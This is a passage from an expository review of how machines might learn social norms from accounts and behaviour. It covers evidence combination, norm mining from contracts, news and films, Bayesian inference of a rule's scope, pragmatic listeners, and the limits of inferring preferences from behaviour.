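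m(C) = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B) / (1 − K), summed over all A and B whose overlap is C

A, B and C are sets of possible evaluations, and K is the sum of the products for which A and B have nothing in common. The rule discards these contradictions and rescales the rest. The result is an interval for each evaluation. Its lower end, belief, includes only the evidence for the evaluation, and its upper end, plausibility, includes everything except the evidence against it.

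Olson and Forbus illustrate this with five statements about eating on a bus. Applying the rule to each in turn gives these values for "permissible", which covers both obligatory and optional:

| New statement | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Bus driver: "You may eat on the bus" | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Friend: "You should not eat on the bus" | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Second friend: "Do not eat on the bus" | 0.08 | 0.09 |
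| Stranger: "You should eat on the bus" | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Sign: "You can eat on the bus" | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The interval has almost closed by the end, although the five sources flatly disagree. It narrows as evidence accumulates, even if the evidence conflicts, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the question is settled. The program accepts an evaluation once the midpoint of its interval reaches 0.9. After the second friend, "impermissible" stands at about 0.91, so the two passengers' statements have outweighed the driver's. The program records the source of each statement and could use this to weight them differently, but this version weights them all equally. The speakers may not even be talking about the same norm. The driver and the sign give the bus company's rule, while the friends may be describing good manners, in which case averaging their statements produces a standard that nobody holds.

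Olson and Forbus taught the program 100 sentences, half of them instructions and half testimony about how often people do something. They wrote some themselves and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. They also gave it 135 sentences that introduced no norm. The program built a frame for all 100 and wrongly built one for 4 of the 135. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned, such as how often people sing at recitals. Because the questions covered the same norms as the lessons, the perfect score shows that the program could keep track of the norms it was taught, but doesn't show that it could process unfamiliar prose.

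The negative examples included very short stories, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The program was right to ignore this sentence under the test's rules, because it states no norm. But it is the closest thing in the dataset to an ordinary account, and Olson and Forbus left learning from stories for later work.

Olson and Forbus's choice of theory would help with such work. They imagine a child visiting a restaurant for the first time who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. Throwing shells might be obligatory there or only optional, and the theory can assign mass to the two possibilities together without dividing it between them. The clerk's willingness to serve Ana is the same kind of evidence. If the mutter were equally strong evidence for "impermissible", the program would be evenly balanced between that and the other two possibilities together.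 Olson and Forbus also acknowledge that their program cannot criticise what it learns, so it would learn a racial stereotype as readily as a rule about buses.

### Mining contracts, bug reports and diplomatic events

Other researchers have looked for norms in documents written for practical purposes. Contracts are the most convenient because they contain explicit words such as "must" and name the party that each duty binds. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, mention a project by Gao and Singh that used 868 contract sentences. According to the review in Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the project produced a prototype set of tools for extracting norms. The thesis also covers work by Aires and colleagues, who compared the extracted clauses with each other and flagged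 conflicts, such as one clause permitting what another prohibits.

Bug reports are a less tidy source of norms. When programmers on open-source projects discuss faults in public, they also tell each other how the project does things. Alcaraz reports that a tool called Norms Miner extracted and classified norms from these discussions with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, so about a quarter of what it labelled as norms was wrong and it missed about a quarter of the actual norms. Still, it recovered some knowledge that the programmers had never set out as rules.

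Murali and colleagues tried the harder task of finding norms that no document states. They used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Each entry records what one country did to another, under one of twenty headings such as "consult", "threaten" or "provide aid". They assembled 513,906 sequences of related events from a year of dealings between governments, starting in June 2018. They then tested 1,640 candidate norms, each of which required or prohibited one kind of event, either always or after some other event.

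For each candidate h they compared how well it explained the data with how well a model without norms, h₀, explained them:

log odds of h against h₀ = Σ [log p(σᵢ | h) − log p(σᵢ | h₀)]

Here σᵢ is one sequence of events, and the sum runs over all of them. Under h, a country complies with some probability, and the other country punishes a violation with some probability. The researchers estimated both probabilities from the same data. They counted disapproval, rejection and reduced relations as sanctions. They left out threats and fighting, which they thought more likely to be subject to norms than to enforce them.

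Of the candidate norms, 173 were more likely than no norm, and 154 of these were conditional obligations. The most likely was an unconditional duty to consult the other country. Governments complied with it 22.5% of the time, and about 1% of violations were sanctioned. The second most likely was a duty to consult a country that has consulted you, with 49.7% compliance. Both have 115,633 instances of compliance, apparently the same ones. The second rate is higher mainly because it excludes sequences in which no country consulted another.

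The duty to consult is an odd sort of norm, because governments neglect it more than three-quarters of the time, almost always without consequence. It scored well because knowing whether a pair of countries consult helps to predict what else they do. Murali and colleagues checked that this was not an accident by generating 58 artificial datasets from the model without norms, and the duty to consult did not improve the fit on any of them. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that countries are expected to consult. The researchers themselves distinguish normal from normative behaviour, and argue that finding sanctions for every inferred norm is some reason to think the norms are real. However, the program counts any later disapproval by the right country as a sanction, whatever its cause. It also counts a violation when no consultation is recorded, although the diplomats may have talked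 without a journalist reporting it.

### Values attached to people in the news

The event codes in such a database omit details from the news reports behind them. A code for "disapprove" does not include what the government objected to or whose conduct the reporter thought responsible. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called NEVU that tests whether language models can recover some of this. NEVU covers values, such as being responsible, rather than norms as such, but it attaches each value to a particular actor and marks whether the actor's conduct agrees with the value or contradicts it.

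The benchmark has 2,865 English articles, labelled at four levels. In a report of an attack at the Paris police headquarters, the smallest unit is a single event, such as the police shooting the attacker. A behaviour chain links the shooting to the sealing-off of the area and the investigation. A story episode covers more of the narrative, and the largest unit is the whole article. The larger units matter because a judgement often depends on what happened next. When Wang and colleagues replaced the events in a behaviour chain with random events involving the same actor, the share of correct values that models found fell by 13 to 19 percentage points.

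Language models did most of the labelling. Three of them proposed values from a list of 54, and the researchers kept a label if all three agreed. Another three models voted yes or no on the remaining proposals. Split votes went to human annotators, who could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the researchers kept these labels only if the annotators all accepted them. "Unknown" is a valuable option, and it would be the right answer to most questions about Ana. But people decided only 9% of the 168,061 final labels, and the procedure discarded the cases they disagreed on, presumably the ones where it matters most whose norm the reader applies. In a separate check of 285 samples, annotators rated about 84% of the value labels correct.

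The models under test had to list the values for a given actor and the direction of each. Their scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, up to a maximum of 100:

| Model | F1 over all levels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model | 13.0 |
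| Llama-3.1-8B after training on the benchmark's examples | 55.3 |

Newer models have since replaced the first three. These models scored low mostly because they chose different values from the ones in the key. They rarely confused good conduct with bad, reversing the direction of a value only about 2% of the time. The large gain from training suggests that much of the task is learning the labellers' habits, such as how many values to list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the three models that proposed the labels, which may have helped it rank first among the untrained models.

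One of the published errors shows why the actor matters. Teresa recalls that her father did nothing about her mother's drinking, which left Teresa to keep the peace. The correct label is that the father contradicted "be responsible". The small Llama model answered that he was responsible, loving and helpful, apparently because fathers usually are. Gemini correctly judged that he fell short but added three more failings. Even the correct label relies on Teresa's account. NEVU links each value to the person whose conduct is being judged, and has no place to record that the judgement is his daughter's.

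"Be responsible" was among the most common values at every level, and "be just" and "be helpful" were also very common. This fits the idea that news is largely about who is to blame and who helped. These frequencies are weak evidence about what people value most, because journalists choose such stories. The researchers also selected articles that emphasised human action or moral framing, and excluded highly sensitive ones.

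### Villains, irony and satire

In fiction, a speaker's views can differ from the author's as much as the author likes. For *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2025) collected the subtitles of 5,435 Hollywood and Bollywood films released after 1990. They preferred films to social media because film dialogue shows one character shaming another directly, while people on social media report on their conflicts second-hand. They searched for words such as "ashamed" and "proud", kept the lines on either side, and removed stock phrases such as "what a shame" by hand. Then they asked the language model GPT-4 who felt the shame or pride, and why.

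GPT-4 supplied 10,445 reasons for shame. Some were very specific, such as not returning calls after intimacy (Hollywood) or giving birth to a girl (Bollywood). Characters in both industries shamed women mostly over sexuality and men over incompetence, so the norms differed by gender. Reviewers checked 100 passages from each industry and found 2% of the Hollywood reasons and 11% of the Bollywood ones wrong. The method worked only where a character used one of the search words. In 200 passages without them, GPT-4 reported unspoken shame 25 times, and both reviewers agreed with it in 5 of those cases.

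Rai and colleagues quote an exchange that illustrates the problem of villains. One character refuses to beg other families to marry his daughters, and seems to propose killing the girls to avoid the shame. Another answers, "I won't let you commit the sin." From this exchange the study extracts the norm that failing to marry off one's daughters is shameful, which is the would-be killer's standard. The scene also contains a much stronger norm, against killing one's children, but a search for shame words would not lead the program to extract it.

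A scene like this makes sense only to viewers who know that some families feel such shame, so it is good evidence that the extracted norm exists. But it gives no reason to think that the film-makers or the audience approve of the norm, and the film may have been made to attack it. A learner would have to store the norm together with who holds it and how the other character replies. *NormSAGE* (2022), an early system for extracting norms from conversations, took a step in this direction by assigning each speaker a culture. In the film *Outsourced*, for example, it marked Todd as American and Puro as Indian. But nationality would not distinguish the two characters in the argument about the daughters.

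When people are being ironic, their words don't match their judgement. If the customer had written that the man at the pharmacy "kindly spared us the trouble of letting him through", the wording would be favourable but the judgement would be the same as before. In a film, "you must be very proud" may be an insult, but a search for "proud" would count it as approval. The actor's face and voice often show which is meant, but subtitles leave out both. *VideoNorms* (2025) keeps them by using clips from eight American and Chinese television shows. A model proposed a norm, whether the characters kept or broke it, and the verbal and non-verbal evidence, and annotators who knew the culture corrected its output.

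The argument for using scripted material is that writers draw on expectations their audience shares. *VideoNorms* cites sociological research to support this. Rai and colleagues also argue that film norms reflect the audience's beliefs, but concede that films exaggerate and that they did not separate comedies and science fiction from other films. For example, a farce about a man who will do anything to avoid queueing depends on the norm that people queue, but shows people breaking it in nearly every scene. Audiences also differ, so *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) had people from the United States, China, India and Iran write down the norms that film plots brought to mind, and compared their lists with GPT-4's.

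Satire is harder still, because the narrator may argue at length for what the author condemns. The narrator of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their children as food. He offers reasons, prices and recipes, anticipates objections, and stays serious throughout. Readers recognise the satire mainly because they already know that people must not eat children, so a learner that relied on the text to teach it that norm would learn the opposite.

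## Inferring a rule from a few accounts

Suppose a learner has read three complaints from customers of the pharmacy and correctly understood what each writer condemns. One writer is angry with a man who walked straight to the counter, another with a woman who joined her sister near the front, and the third with a boy who left to feed a parking meter and then took back his old place. These incidents fit both the rule "Do not get ahead of people who are waiting" and the rule "Do not make other customers wait longer than they must". The second rule would also condemn people who count out coins or chat with the pharmacist. Either rule might have an exception for customers who ask first. The learner can't determine from three incidents which rule the customers hold, but can infer that some rules are much more probable than others.

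### Weighing candidate rules

The usual way to calculate this is Bayesian inference. The learner lists candidate rules and gives each one a score:

P(h | accounts) ∝ P(h) × Π P(account | h)

Here h is a candidate rule, including its scope (the acts and circumstances to which it applies) and any exceptions. P(h) is the prior probability, which is how plausible the rule was before the learner read anything. P(account | h) is the likelihood, which is the probability that an account like this one would turn up if h were the rule. Π means multiplying the likelihoods of all the accounts together, and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the scores still need rescaling to add up to one. To compare two rules, the learner can skip the rescaling and multiply the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

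The inference depends heavily on the prior, which is the learner's earlier knowledge of what rules are usually like. If all three offenders wore blue coats, "People in blue coats must stay away from the counter" would fit the complaints as well as the other rules do. The learner can dismiss it as absurd only because of the prior.

### The size principle

The likelihood favours rules with a small scope. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend on the telephone has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it would be a strange coincidence with a ten-sided one. Each particular series of rolls is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times more likely with a six-sided die than with a ten-sided one. The size principle generalises the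 example. Among hypotheses that fit all the evidence, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most support, and its advantage multiplies with every new observation.

Suppose that in the pharmacy the narrow rule about getting ahead covers four kinds of act: the three in the complaints and leaving a bag in the line to hold a place. The broad rule about delays covers those four and sixteen more. If a complaint is equally likely to concern any kind of act the rule covers, the three complaints have a likelihood of (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/20)³, or 1/8,000, under the broad one. The evidence favours the narrow rule by 125 to 1. A learner who initially thought the broad rule ten times as probable, perhaps after reading that the locals hate delays of any kind, should now favour the narrow rule by 12.5 to 1.

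An exception narrows a rule's scope, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose each of the four acts can be done with or without asking first. A rule with an exception for people who ask then covers half as many cases as a rule without one. If none of the three offenders asked, the evidence favours the exception by 2³, or 8 to 1. The same arithmetic also favours pointless exceptions. If no complaint concerned a Tuesday, "Do not push in, except on Tuesdays" gains a slight lead over the plain rule after three complaints, and a lead of about five million to one after a hundred. A learner therefore needs a prior that counts against pointless exceptions. It should also check whether the pharmacy opens on Tuesdays, since closure could explain the lack of complaints.

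In its strict form, the model also gives zero likelihood to any complaint outside a rule's scope, so one irritable customer's complaint about coins would permanently eliminate the narrow rule. Allowing for mistaken accounts fixes this. If 5% of complaints have nothing to do with the rule and are spread evenly over a hundred kinds of act, the complaint about coins counts 96 to 1 against the narrow rule, while the other three together count about 122 to 1 in its favour. These nearly cancel out, so the learner returns to roughly its initial beliefs.

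### How the writer chose the incident

The figure of 125 depends on the assumption that the examples were drawn from the acts the rule covers, which researchers on concept learning call strong sampling. In weak sampling, somebody picks acts without regard to the rule and labels them afterwards. Suppose the learner picks three moments from the camera footage at random and asks a regular customer about each. The moments happen to show the same three acts, and the customer condemns all of them. The customer would be certain to give these answers under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favour of the broad rule.

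Under weak sampling, the learner can still narrow the rule down from acts that people find acceptable. If one of the moments had shown a man counting out coins and the customer had seen nothing wrong with it, that single answer would have eliminated the broad rule. Under strong sampling, the learner relies instead on the absence of complaints about coins.

Complaints are closer to strong sampling, because people who write them usually start from a grievance. So are the cautionary tales that parents tell, because parents choose the incident to illustrate the rule. A letter to an advice column is closer to weak sampling, because the writer describes what she did before anyone has judged it, although people seldom write in about conduct that is obviously fine. News includes both kinds. A reporter may cover a councillor's parking because he broke a rule, but would cover a fire whether or not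 anyone was at fault, and the neighbour who condemns the landlord appears later in the article.

A learner can allow for both possibilities. Suppose each complaint has a one in ten chance of being about an act drawn from those the rule covers, and is otherwise about an act drawn from a hundred kinds regardless of the rule. The three complaints still favour the narrow rule by about 14 to 1, so the size principle has a considerable effect even when the chance of strong sampling is modest.

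Unequal reporting rates distort the inference more. The calculation assumed that under the broad rule people would complain about all twenty kinds of act equally often. If pushing in angers people most, it might account for 90% of their complaints even though they also object to the other delays. Under the broad rule, the probability that three complaints are all about pushing in is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, so they favour the narrow rule by only 1.4 to 1. Unequal reporting is more realistic for anecdotes and news, so a learner that applies the size principle to them without correcting for it will tend to infer rules that are too narrow.

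### Experiments on scope

People seem to follow something like the size principle when they learn rules. Many moral rules forbid causing an outcome but do not forbid allowing it. Some theorists attribute this distinction to emotion and others to an innate moral grammar. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that people infer it from examples, by the same principle psychologists had already used to explain how people learn words. The ways of causing harm are a subset of the ways of causing or allowing it, so if every known violation involves someone causing harm, the narrower rule is more probable.

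A blog post about the paper, *Learning social rules* (2016), describes experiments in which participants saw sample violations and then judged new cases. When the samples showed only people whose actions caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. They counted such failures as violations only when the samples had included some.

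In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) reported that participants inferred a rule against acting from a single sample violation. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain such confidence, because one example raises the odds only by the ratio of the two scopes. Ayars and Nichols suggested that people also use an "overhypothesis", a general expectation about rules formed by learning many of them. If most rules people have learned concern acts, they will expect the next one to concern acts too.

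They tested this by varying the rules people had seen. In one study, participants learned either three rules that forbade only producing an outcome or three that also forbade allowing it. Those who had learned the broader rules were more likely to think that a further, unrelated rule forbade allowing its outcome. In another study, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In the last, participants who had read laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. The prior in the formula can therefore come from evidence about other rules. A machine that has read thousands of rules could acquire a prior in the same way, but that prior would reflect any imbalance among those rules.

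Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the scope. They asked 480 adults to imagine an island of about a hundred creatures from two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether other creatures with ribbons, including some from the other group, were breaking the rule. They then repeated the task with hats.

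The group with the violations made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the island. If the rule applied to everybody, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, but not from a large majority. If the group's share is β, a learner who starts with even odds should assign probability β⁴ / (1 + β⁴) to the rule covering everybody.

| Share of the island in the group with violations | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction with even prior odds |
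|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The judgements moved in the predicted direction, although ribbon-wearing was equally common in both groups in every version. Simply assuming that each group has its own rules would not produce that pattern. But people extended the rule far more often than the model did, which Partington and colleagues attribute to a prior favouring rules that include everybody.

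There may be another explanation for the published averages. No single prior fits all three rows, since the top row requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 for the inclusive rule and the bottom row only about 2 to 1. A learner who started with even odds and counted the four violations together as roughly 0.6 of one independent example would extend the rule 28%, 40% and 47% of the time, almost exactly as the adults did. Perhaps the adults doubted that the four were picked at random from all the rule-breakers. Some bias toward the inclusive rule remains, however. In another version, with only one group on the island, 71% applied the rule to an outsider, whereas the model with even odds predicts 50% whatever weight the examples get. The adults' results are also averages over people who may have reasoned quite differently.

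Partington and colleagues repeated the study with 120 children, using only the 20% and 80% versions. When the violations came from the small group, seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 38% of their judgements, compared with 66% for five- and six-year-olds. The older children responded to group size much as adults did. The younger ones mostly judged that the rule applied to everyone regardless of group size, though how they stated the rule themselves varied somewhat with group size.

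The results imply that biased reporting can mislead people about whom a norm covers, as well as about how common a behaviour is. Partington and colleagues describe objectionable norms that favour one group as partly a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, in which the fault lies in the evidence people receive. If a local paper reported queue-jumping only when tourists did it, a learner that followed the size principle would conclude that residents may push in. But the experiment used neutral clothing rules for invented creatures, with explicit labels and only two plausible scopes. Partington and colleagues caution against generalising from it to how people learn real norms.

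### Objections to learning scope this way

Shaun Nichols developed the theory into a book, *Rational Rules* (2021). May welcomes much of it but doubts it covers enough of morality. Parents tell children not to lie and rarely go through the exceptions. May thinks children learn these partly by deliberating and partly from experience, as they notice that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one hardly hurts. The size principle can favour an exception someone has already thought of, but it doesn't explain how they thought of it.

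May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. The theory can accommodate omissions, since examples of wrong ones will teach a rule about them. But the learner has to encounter such examples, and an omission can be recounted only if somebody noticed it. If a customer fails to tell an old man that he has dropped his prescription, the incident may never appear in anyone's story.

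*Learning social rules* objects that people can ask what a rule is for. It accepts that the experiments describe how people learn arbitrary rules or even laws, but argues that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. Someone who knows a rule's purpose can see where the rule falls short of it, much as legislators do when they close a loophole. It is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that would apply to men and not to women, and dividing people by odd and even birthdays would make as much sense as dividing them by sex.

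The Bayesian model can accommodate part of this objection, because a learner can include purposes among its candidates. Suppose the pharmacy introduces numbered tickets. A machine that has learned "Do not walk past people who are waiting" will stop a customer whose number has just come up, while one that has learned "Serve people in the order they arrived" will let her through. Both rules fit the old complaints, so the prior has to supply the knowledge of what queues are for. The rest of the objection is about whether a rule is good, which evidence about the rule a community holds doesn't show.

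May makes a similar point about moral change. Nichols's learners depend on what their parents or society count as violations, which may be a poor guide to ethics. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades, among both old and young. May suggests that many people already loved a child or friend who then came out, and could not reconcile this with their general disapproval. On this account, they revised a rule because it conflicted with something else they believed, not because they had seen a better sample of violations. A learner that only infers the scope of existing norms could detect such a change only after it had spread.

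### A hundred accounts of one incident

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the accounts are independent, but written accounts often are not. If all three complaints describe the same man, because one customer posted the story and two others repeated it, the learner has only one example. The evidence then favours the narrow rule by 5 to 1, which reduces the prior odds for the broad rule from 10 to 1 to 2 to 1. Counting the retellings separately would have wrongly made the narrow rule more probable.

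Statisticians have a standard correction for partial dependence. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average rises to σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n. The effective number is how many independent measurements would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred retellings count as 100/20.8, or about 5, independent accounts. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which here is 5, so a million retellings would add almost nothing to the first hundred. The formula strictly applies only to averages, but a learner can use the effective number as a rough exponent in place of the number of accounts. Three complaints with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1, so the odds in favour of the narrow rule are about 31 to 1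 instead of 125 to 1.

The correlation is usually unknown and varies between pairs of accounts. Two posts that share a misspelt name are probably copies, while complaints from strangers in different towns may be almost independent. A sensible procedure would be to group the accounts by incident, count each incident once, and use the formula for looser connections, such as several incidents from one newspaper.

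Someone who retells the story of the man at the counter adds no evidence about what he did. But if she says he deserved to go to the back, she adds a second opinion about the norm, since another reader could have taken his side. A learner should therefore discount retellings heavily as evidence about the incident, but less heavily as evidence about the norm. Some discount is still needed because people who have heard only the angry version may well judge the man more harshly than if they had been there.

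The independence of accounts also affects how widely a norm seems to apply. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020), found that people use consensus to decide whether a moral claim is true universally or only relative to some standard. May illustrates the reasoning with a child in Australia who assumes that July is a winter month everywhere, until people in films call it a summer month. This disagreement suggests that the claim holds only in some places. Agreement is evidence for a wide scope only if those who agree could have disagreed, so a thousand posts from one town's forum are weak evidence of whether queueing rules hold elsewhere.

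### Listeners who assume that the speaker wants to help

All these likelihoods depend on why somebody wrote the account. Researchers have worked this out most fully for speakers who are trying to teach. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) modelled a listener that learns what is valuable from such a speaker's statements. The task is a contextual bandit, in which a learner sees a few options, picks one and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect which options come next.

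The options are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value. The speaker knows these values and the listener doesn't. The speaker can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "Spots are worth 1".

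A literal listener told to pick a particular mushroom does so if it is there and otherwise picks at random. When it hears a description, it discards every set of values that contradicts the statement. Instructions therefore work well in the patch where the speaker gives them, but descriptions are more useful in patches the speaker has never seen.

A helpful speaker takes this into account. If the listener will visit H patches, including the present one, the model gives each possible utterance a usefulness of:

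U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward that a literal listener can expect in this patch after hearing the utterance, and U_future is the average over all possible patches. The speaker tends to choose the more useful utterance, through the same exponential formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses for choices of action. The pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the utterance to the values:

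P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here w is a set of values, u is the utterance and s is the patch. The formula sums over H because the listener may not know how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Otherwise, it is the formula for norms, with values in place of rules and an utterance in place of an account. For example, the guide might say to take the spotted red mushroom from a patch that also contains a striped red one. A literal listener learns which mushroom to pick, while a pragmatic listener also learns that spots are probably worth more than stripes, which it can use in the next patch.

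To see how people give advice, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants play a guide to mushroom-picking tourists, choosing utterances from menus. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, and only the first was visible. Across 2,772 utterances, participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, as the model predicted. The researchers then gave the utterances to several artificial listeners and measured how well each would choose across all possible patches, where picking at random earns 0 on average and picking perfectly earns 1.75. They also let each listener keep learning by trial and error and measured its regret, the total reward it lost compared with always choosing the best option.

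| Listener | Average reward | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | not measured | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the number of patches worked about as well as knowing it, probably because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. Pragmatic inference improved on literal reading overall, but it raised the average reward by 0.42 for instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The model assumes that speakers care only about the listener's reward and will exaggerate to increase it, for example by saying that spots are worth 2. The pragmatic listener therefore gave considerable probability to other values when it was told "Spots are worth 1". Participants had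 nearly always told the truth, so this correction reduced the reward.

Unlike these guides, the customer who wrote to her friend about the pharmacy was not trying to improve her friend's conduct, and her friend already knew how to queue. The guides and the listeners also saw the same patch, whereas a reader of the message doesn't know what other options the man had. But her remark that he could have asked first resembles an instruction, since it names one better act in one situation. The mushroom results suggest that inference beyond the literal words helps most with remarks of this kind, if the reader can reconstruct the circumstances.

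The comparison doesn't hold for what the customer leaves out. The pragmatic listener infers that features a describer doesn't mention probably matter less, because a helpful speaker would have mentioned the important ones. May reports a related argument by Nichols that people learn to treat acts as permitted unless a rule forbids them because of how teachers select what to tell them. These inferences are reasonable for an etiquette guide or a parent's list of prohibitions. But the customer's message doesn't mention taking medicine out of other people's bags, and the same inferences would wrongly imply that this matters less than pushing in.

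Sumers and colleagues cite earlier work that found it safest to assume that a person is not teaching. A more ambitious learner could assign a probability to each motive the writer might have and sum over them, as the pragmatic listener does with the number of patches. This was easy in the experiment, which had six possible horizons and 25 possible utterances, but people write about each other for many more reasons and in any words they like. The model wrongly expected the mushroom guides to exaggerate, but someone who posts a review to get an apology from the pharmacist has good reason to do so.

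## Why behaviour alone does not settle the norm, and what words add

Inverse reinforcement learning can find a penalty for pushing in from the pharmacy footage because it assumes that customers mostly choose what serves their goals. But people also forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs, so a realistic learner has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

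### Three customers who behave alike

The proof describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person's policy, π, lists what they would do in every possible situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π.

Take a customer who always goes to the end of the line, with the earlier scores of −10 for joining the line and −16 for walking past people to the counter. At least three pairs fit:

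| Planner | Score for joining the line | Score for going to the counter | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest score | −10 | −16 | Joins the line |
| Picks the lowest score | +10 | +16 | Joins the line |
| Joins the line whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 | Joins the line |

The rational customer waits because they dislike pushing in. The perfectly anti-rational customer would love to push in but always makes the wrong choice, so they wait too. The third waits out of fixed habit and wants nothing. A machine that tried to give each customer what they want would protect the queue for the first, help the second push in, and have no reason to do anything for the third.

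More footage does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the whole policy, including what the customer would do in situations that nobody has filmed. All three pairs make the same predictions even if the pharmacy introduces numbered tickets or the customer's child falls ill. The one-line proof is that for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling every reward changes nobody's choices, and watching a rational person in enough different environments resolves much of the rest.

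The ambiguity is dangerous for a machine that acts on its best guess. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that the evidence cannot exclude.

### Preferring simple explanations

The anti-rational customer seems a silly hypothesis, and scientists normally dismiss silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. By this measure, the silly explanations are simple too. A program that searches for the lowest score is about as short as one that searches for the highest, so reversing both the planner and the rewards adds almost no length. The habit explanation needs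 little more than the policy itself, which every explanation has to generate. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

This part of the argument holds for any "reasonable" programming language, which excludes languages rigged to make one favoured answer short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the silly ones. Their evidence includes experiments in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

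These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complicated, which is a weaker claim than the conjecture. Human conduct is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might work through people's real goals and flaws. In that case, the sensible explanation would be slightly simpler than the bare habit. But its mirror image, with planner and rewards both reversed, would be about as simple, so the learner still could not tell whether people like or hate pushing in.

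### Kasparov's chess and normative assumptions

Stuart Russell, who helped invent inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether the result matters in practice. He gave the example of a game that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong reports the objection in a later post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*.

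Armstrong agrees with Russell about Kasparov's game, but describes playing chess with his young daughter. To encourage her, he sometimes tried to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes failed because she missed the trick he had left for her. He therefore did what Russell thought ridiculous in Kasparov's case. The two cases differ in context, such as the $700,000 at stake in the match against Deep Blue. A learner would also have to know that dollars matter to people in a way that Monopoly money doesn't, although both are colourful pieces of paper.

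Russell's example shows that people can often infer a goal with confidence, which is consistent with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions.

In *Normative assumptions*, a post about regret, Armstrong explains how a normative assumption would enter the calculation. Suppose the man who walked to the pharmacy counter says on his way back, "I shouldn't have done that." He may be a considerate person who acted on impulse, or an inconsiderate one who says such things out of habit. If both explanations predict the walk and the remark equally well, a learner that starts with even odds has no reason to change them. A learner that assumes expressions of regret are usually accurate makes an extra update,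 perhaps to 9 to 1 in favour of the considerate man. It could get the same result by adjusting its prior probabilities.

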